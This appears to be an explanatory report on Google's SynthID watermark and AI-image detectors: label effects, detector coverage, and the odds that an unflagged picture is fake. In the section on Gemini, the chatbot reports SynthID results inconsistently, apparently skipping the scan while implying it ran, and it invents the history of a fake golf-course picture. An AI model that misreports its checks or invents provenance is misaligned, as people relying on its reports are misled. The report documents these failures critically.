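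#### How far this applies to the sparkle

The labels that lowered belief in pictures were all written in words. Most viewers of a Gemini picture have to notice a small sparkle, recognise it and connect it with AI, and some will fail at each step. The sparkle's average effect across all viewers is therefore probably well below 0.27 standard deviations, and perhaps below 0.14.

The star may work about as well as the words for viewers who already know the symbol. Most of its benefit would then go to people who follow AI closely, who were probably harder to fool anyway.

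### Labels can make other pictures look more genuine

If a feed labels some AI pictures, viewers may reasonably assume the rest are real. Psychologists call a version of this the implied truth effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues trace it to a 2020 study by Pennycook and others, in which warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe headlines without a warning. In the study's first experiment, this side effect was about a third as large as the warnings' effect on the headlines that carried them.

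Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for the same effect with pictures. Participants who saw labels on some posts rated the unlabelled posts as more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations, or about two points out of 100. That is about a fifth of the label's direct effect.

Trust in unlabelled real photographs rose by 2.4 points, which is an improvement. Trust in unlabelled AI pictures rose by only 1.1 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The study was too small to show whether the two increases differ, so the harmful increase in trust in AI pictures could be close to zero or as large as the increase for real photographs.

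As a rough calculation, suppose labels lower belief in the AI pictures that carry them by nine points and raise belief in unlabelled AI pictures by two points. Labels would then reduce total belief in AI pictures only if they covered more than about 18% of them. The real threshold is probably lower, because people have less reason to rely on labels when they see very few of them.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube using 10,722 posts on sensitive subjects such as elections. Experts examined 500 of the posts, and the platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified. The researchers also uploaded files with standard provenance signals from ten AI tools, and the platforms labelled 61% of them. The audit took place around the time of Google's announcement, but it measured whether platforms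 labelled AI content, not how viewers responded to the loss of the sparkle watermark.

It is unclear whether the August change will strengthen or weaken the implied truth effect. Viewers who look for the sparkle may at first take its absence as a sign that an image is real, but they may stop expecting it if it becomes rare. Both effects are probably small, because viewers who never noticed the sparkle will not see that it is gone.

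### An estimate for 1,000 pictures

In the invented example of 1,000 realistic Gemini pictures, 300 would have lost their sparkle to cropping anyway. If 40% of the other 700 come from accounts with the mark turned off, the setting removes the sparkle from 280 pictures. If one person looks at each picture and a quarter of viewers would have noticed the sparkle, 70 of the 1,000 viewers miss a warning they would otherwise have seen.

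| Quantity | Invented value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures whose makers would have cropped out the sparkle anyway | 300 in 1,000 | None published |
| Share of the rest made with the mark off | 40% | None published |
| Viewers who would notice the sparkle | 25% | None for a small logo |
| Viewers who take an unmarked AI picture for real | Not used above | 37% in the game that Roca and colleagues analysed |
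| Extra viewers who reject a false claim because of a label | Not used above | About 3 in 100, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues |

The estimate that 70 viewings lose a warning depends on three guesses, and it changes a lot with them. It falls to 14 if only 5% of viewers notice the sparkle and rises to 168 if 60% do. If half of the people who notice the sparkle don't know what it means, each of these figures falls by half.

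If the 70 viewers spot AI pictures about as well as the players of Microsoft's game did, 26 of them will mistake the picture for a real photograph. The number could be higher, since the players were watching for AI pictures. If every picture also came with a false claim, and the sparkle watermark worked as well as a written label, about two of the 70 would believe the claim because the watermark was missing.

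Two people in 1,000 viewings is a small effect, and probably an overestimate for such a faint mark. But some images get far more views than others. The deepfakes in Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample had a median of 160,000 views. If a picture with that many views lost its sparkle watermark, and each view came from a different person, the same assumptions would give 40,000 lost warnings and about 1,100 more people who believed something false.

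## August to December 2026: checking a picture that carries no visible mark

By the end of 2026, people who suspected that a picture with no sparkle was AI-generated could check it in more places than in August, when Google released the Media watermark setting. The most important addition was SynthID.com, a website Google opened on 7 October where people can test a file for the invisible watermark. Unlike Gemini's check in August, it recognises pictures from ChatGPT as well as from Google's own tools.

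These tools are good at confirming that a picture is AI-generated but much worse at showing that it isn't. Many AI image generators don't use SynthID, so the detector gives the same negative result for their fakes as it does for a real photograph.

### From one chatbot to a public website

Google offered the first public check in Gemini in November 2025. Kohli and Richardson said that Gemini would look for the SynthID watermark and also "use its own reasoning" to tell the user more about the picture. Google later added a check for Content Credentials, the signed record in the file, but in August that check did not yet work in the iPhone app.

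Besides the quota of about ten images a day, Google limited files to 100 MB and videos to less than 90 seconds. Gemini also accepted Content Credentials only in version 2.2 of the standard or later, and treated them as fully trusted only if they came from products on an approved C2PA list. It could therefore report a genuine record from an older program as invalid, so that message alone is not evidence of tampering.

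In May 2026, Google announced that it was bringing both checks to Search and to its Chrome browser. *Google is Bringing SynthID and C2PA Verification to Search and Chrome* (Sha, 2026) explained that people using Chrome on a computer would be able to right-click a picture to check it. On an Android phone, they could use Circle to Search, which looks up whatever is on the screen. This removes most of the saving and uploading that made the Gemini check impractical for a social feed, but viewers still need a reason to suspect the picture.

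Few people seem to have used Gemini to check a file for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. By May, users had run the check 50 million times, according to a summary of Google's announcement on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. Google had by then put SynthID on more than 100 billion images and videos, or about 2,000 for every check. The rate for Google's own output was even lower, since some of the files people checked must have come from elsewhere.

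Google also built tools for companies. InfoQ (2026) described a paid cloud service that helps businesses find AI pictures from Google and other popular models, for example to catch insurance fraud. Credentio, the free code for reading Content Credentials, came out in August. Ordinary people will benefit from these tools only if the websites and apps they use adopt them.

SynthID.com is open to anyone who signs in with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presented it as a standalone way to identify media from Google and its industry partners. It grew out of the SynthID Detector, which Kohli had opened to a waiting list of journalists and researchers in May 2025.

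Other companies also released detectors in 2026, probably partly because California's AI Transparency Act required large AI companies to offer a free detection tool from 2 August. The EBU (2026), an alliance of public broadcasters, compared several of these detectors that summer.

| Check | What it looks for | Whose AI media it can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Search and Chrome | SynthID and Content Credentials | Google's by SynthID; other companies' if the file still has a supported record |
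| SynthID.com | SynthID | Google's, OpenAI's, Nvidia's and Kakao's |
| OpenAI's detector | SynthID and Content Credentials | OpenAI's images and audio, but not its videos |
| Meta's detector | Content Seal, Meta's own invisible watermark | Meta's |
| TikTok's detector | Invisible watermarks and Content Credentials | Media from TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools |

Checking a doubtful picture carefully might therefore mean visiting three or four sites, since each can rule out only its own group of generators. A reporter may do this for an important picture, but hardly anyone else will.

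### Which pictures SynthID.com covers

SynthID's partners add less coverage of pictures in a social feed than the list suggests. Nvidia uses SynthID on the output of its Cosmos models, which mostly make simulated scenes for training robots and self-driving cars. Kakao is a South Korean internet company with mainly domestic users. Most of the AI pictures that SynthID.com can recognise probably come from Google and OpenAI.

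OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images on 19 May 2026, so the site will probably miss ChatGPT pictures made before then. Many of those are still online, and someone who wants to mislead people about a current event can reuse an old picture.

Apple is the most important later addition. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reported on the day the site opened that the site would "soon" work with Apple's models. On 27 October, *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone* (Chawake, 2026) reported that the update puts SynthID on pictures from Image Playground, Apple's image-making app, and on some photographs that people edit with AI. The product's home page, *Google SynthID* (Google DeepMind), also lists Apple as coming soon. Apple can add the watermark before Google's site is ready to recognise it, so an iPhone picture may not get a positive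 result yet.

It is less clear which AI audio SynthID.com can identify. Sood (2026), in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*, reported in June that ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices, was adding the watermark to its audio. The site accepts audio files, but Google did not name ElevenLabs among the partners whose media it recognised at launch, so a negative result for a suspicious voice recording may not rule out ElevenLabs.

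The largest gap is the companies that haven't joined. Meta and ByteDance have their own watermarks, and the site does not cover Grok or Midjourney. Anyone can also run a freely available image model on their own computer, where no company can enforce a watermark.

### Gemini's answers mix a scan with a guess

Gemini's check can go wrong even if the watermark works, because users reach the detector through a chatbot, which can misreport the result or fail to run the scan.

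The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) gives the clearest example. In January, the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept uploaded the White House picture, a cropped copy of it and Noem's version, and asked Gemini to check them for SynthID.

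Gemini said SynthID results showed that Google's AI had probably made or altered the first two, and that Noem's picture appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story based partly on this. A Google spokesperson then said the company could not reproduce the result, so the reporters tried again. This time Gemini did not mention SynthID and called the crying picture "an authentic photograph". It also described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, although the picture showed her in tears. On the third attempt, Gemini said a SynthID check showed the image was not made with Google's AI.

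The picture was doctored, and the White House did not deny it. But nobody outside Google can tell whether Gemini detected a watermark that wasn't there in its first answer or missed a real one in its third. Google had the files and could search its logs, but it never explained why the answers differed.

The fault was probably in the chatbot. A detector should give the same file the same score every time unless its maker updates it, and these tests were only hours apart. But Gemini has to choose whether to run the scan and then put the result into words. The second answer suggests that it skipped the scan and gave its own poor assessment of the picture.

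A chatbot that judges a picture by its appearance can fail to recognise one made by its own company's AI. In November 2025, AFP reported that Google's AI Mode, a chatbot in Search, had called a fake picture authentic. AFP's fact-checkers traced the person who made it and found that it came from Google's AI. Kohli and Richardson wrote that month that SynthID checks would come to Search soon, so AI Mode was probably still relying on its own judgement, and its mistake is little evidence of how well SynthID works.

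Gemini made a subtler mistake in October 2026. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, used Gemini to make a picture of President Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a purple McDonald's mascot. Novak uploaded it to Gemini, which correctly said, without being asked, that AI had generated or edited it. But Gemini also said the original photograph, without Grimace, was taken in March 2024 at Trump's golf club in West Palm Beach.

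Gizmodo could find no such photograph. When Novak asked for it, Gemini linked to a picture of the two men shaking hands. The warning was right, but the invented history could still mislead readers because it presented a wholly fake scene as a real meeting with a cartoon character added. If the third figure had been a wanted criminal instead of Grimace, a reader might have concluded that the criminal had been added but the golf game was real.

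This single picture doesn't show how often Gemini invents such details, but it is a good reason to separate the two parts of Gemini's answer. The SynthID scan result and a signed history from Content Credentials are evidence. A story about where and when somebody took the picture is evidence only if it comes with a source that the user can open.

SynthID.com seems to avoid the problem by giving a standard result without a conversation. In a screenshot in GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026), the positive result for a video of a raccoon eating a sandwich reads "SynthID was detected: This media was made with Google AI."

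Novak uploaded a version of the golf picture from Grok and got the negative result, "It is unlikely that this media was made with AI from a SynthID partner." A note on the site added that the picture might come from a company outside the scheme, or from a partner's tool before that partner adopted SynthID. This is much better than the careless wording on Google's help page for Gemini. As Novak noticed, "unlikely" leaves room for the detector to be wrong. The note also covers the gaps in coverage, which let fakes pass more often than detector errors do.

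### How well the marks survive ordinary use

SynthID does well in existing tests, including the laboratory trials by Gowal and colleagues and the repeated-editing test from Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) that McKay cited in Gizmodo. A picture still clear enough to fool people probably still has a detectable watermark, if nobody has tried to remove it.

However, the EBU found that Google's detector missed the watermark in a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI picture. People often take such photographs to send a friend something from a television or a colleague's laptop. This was a single failure, and the EBU does not say how many times it tried, but Google's published tests of everyday edits did not give a separate result for photographs of screens.

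Someone could also deliberately remove the SynthID watermark, although Google said in May that the removal methods people had claimed by then did not work, according to *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*.

In July, Reuters found that a much simpler change, cropping, stopped Meta's new detector from recognising some of Meta's own AI pictures. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that its watermark should survive common edits, but that heavy cropping could destroy it. The EBU's account gives no failure rate, so it doesn't show that Meta's watermark is generally worse than SynthID. But cropping is one of the first things people do to a picture, so a detector that can't handle it will miss many reposted pictures.

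#### Social networks could check for everyone

A social network can look for these marks once, when someone uploads a picture, and then show a label to every viewer. This would help people who would never think to open a detector. But in the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, the networks failed to label about four in ten of the AI files that still had standard provenance signals.

That is disappointing, because those files still had their signals when they arrived and should have been easy to label. Lost metadata therefore cannot explain the missing labels. The networks labelled an even smaller share of the deepfakes that experts found among real posts. Part of the difference may come from pictures that had lost their marks on the way or never had any, although the two samples also differed in other ways.

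The audit measured whether networks label posts, not whether they leave Content Credentials in the copy that viewers can save. A network could read the credentials, label the post and still delete the credentials from the picture. People who saw the post on that network would still see the label, but anyone who downloaded the picture and uploaded it to Gemini would get no signed history.

### What "not detected" means

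Suppose a newsroom collects 100 real photographs and 100 AI fakes. Forty of the fakes come from models that SynthID.com covers. The detector catches 36 of these and misses four that were edited too heavily. It cannot catch the other 60 fakes, because they never had the watermark. For simplicity, assume it flags none of the real photographs.

The detector has now flagged 36 pictures, all of them fake. It found nothing in the other 164, of which 100 are real photographs and 64 are fakes. A picture with the result "not detected" therefore has a 39% chance of being fake. The chance was 50% before the check, so a negative result is some evidence that a picture is real, but not enough to justify publishing it.

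These numbers are invented because no one has published the share of fakes that come from covered models. Changing them shows what would make a negative result more useful.

| Fakes from covered models, out of 100 | Share of those the detector catches | Fakes among the undetected pictures | Chance that an undetected picture is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91 of 191 | 48% |
| 40 | 90% | 64 of 164 | 39% |
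| 40 | 100% | 60 of 160 | 38% |
| 50 | 90% | 55 of 155 | 35% |
| 80 | 90% | 28 of 128 | 22% |

A perfect detector would find only four more fakes than the ordinary one. It would help more if the watermark covered another ten of the fakes, even with the ordinary detector. Google's agreements with OpenAI and Apple may therefore improve the check more than strengthening the watermark further.

The first row may be the most realistic for harmful pictures. People who want to deceive others can choose a generator that doesn't add SynthID, so the generators that do add it could produce a large share of all AI pictures but a small share of the harmful ones. As Google adds partners, some of these people will move to generators that still don't add it.

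The answer also depends on how suspicious the picture was to begin with. If *p* is the chance that it is fake before the check, *c* the share of fakes that come from covered models and *d* the share of those that the detector catches, then:

*Chance of a fake after "not detected" = p(1 − cd) / (p(1 − cd) + 1 − p)*

In the newsroom example, *p* is 0.5, *c* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.9, which gives a 39% chance that the picture is fake after a negative result. If a reporter receives an unusual picture of a kind that is fake four times out of five, a negative result lowers the chance from 80% to 72%. For an ordinary picture in a feed where one in 20 is fake, the chance falls from 5% to about 3%. The result should not change anyone's mind much in either of these cases.

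Many people will probably take a missing watermark to mean that a picture is real, as Novak expects. Ziv makes a similar argument in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* (*Time*, 2026), warning that these tools may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in what appears genuine. The warning is reasonable, but it applies mainly to people who misread the result. Someone who understands the result can still gain a lot from the 36 fakes the detector caught.

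The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, points out that SynthID's tool detects a watermark rather than AI itself. Given three pictures of a bus in floodwater, one from Gemini, one from Grok and one from a resident's camera, SynthID.com should flag the Gemini picture, but it will give the same answer for the Grok picture and the resident's photo.

#### Software that needs no watermark

Some detectors look for signs of AI in the picture itself, so they could in principle tell the Grok bus from the real one. Google's service for businesses works partly by looking for tiny flaws and unusual noise patterns in the pixels. Nvidia released a similar video detector for newsrooms in the summer of 2026, and the EBU got mixed results from a demonstration version.

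Such software can also mistake real pictures for AI-generated ones. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video from a café to disprove rumours of his death, a detector called Hive rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, reports that people used the result to claim that he had been killed. Comparison with other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was genuine. A light edit that slightly blurred the background had apparently caused the error.

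A watermark detector is much less likely to make this mistake, because it looks for a pattern that somebody had to add. It misses far more fakes, but its positive results are more reliable. It makes sense to check for the watermark first, and to treat a percentage from the other kind of software as a reason to investigate further.

### Real photographs can carry SynthID too

A positive result also needs some care, because Google puts SynthID on photographs that people edit with its AI, and Apple now does the same with some iPhone edits. As more people use these tools to remove a stranger from the background or tidy the sky, more real photographs will have the watermark.

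In the newsroom example, suppose the owners of five of the 100 real photographs touched them up with a covered AI tool. The detector would flag those five as well as the 36 fakes, so about one in eight flagged pictures would show something that really happened. Those five flags would be correct, because AI did change the files, but a user who read "made with Google AI" would probably think the whole scene was invented.

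Content Credentials can clear this up if they are still in the file. In a demonstration Sha describes, Google's check showed that a picture came from a Pixel phone's camera and was then edited with AI in Google Photos.

The same record can help prove that a photograph is real, which a watermark search cannot do. Google's Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to attach Content Credentials to its photographs without an extra app, according to daily.dev, and Meta planned to label pictures taken with a camera. If a resident photographed the flooded bus with such a phone, the picture would have a signed record from the start. A screenshot would lose that record, so the resident would need to keep the original file and send it to anyone who doubts the picture.
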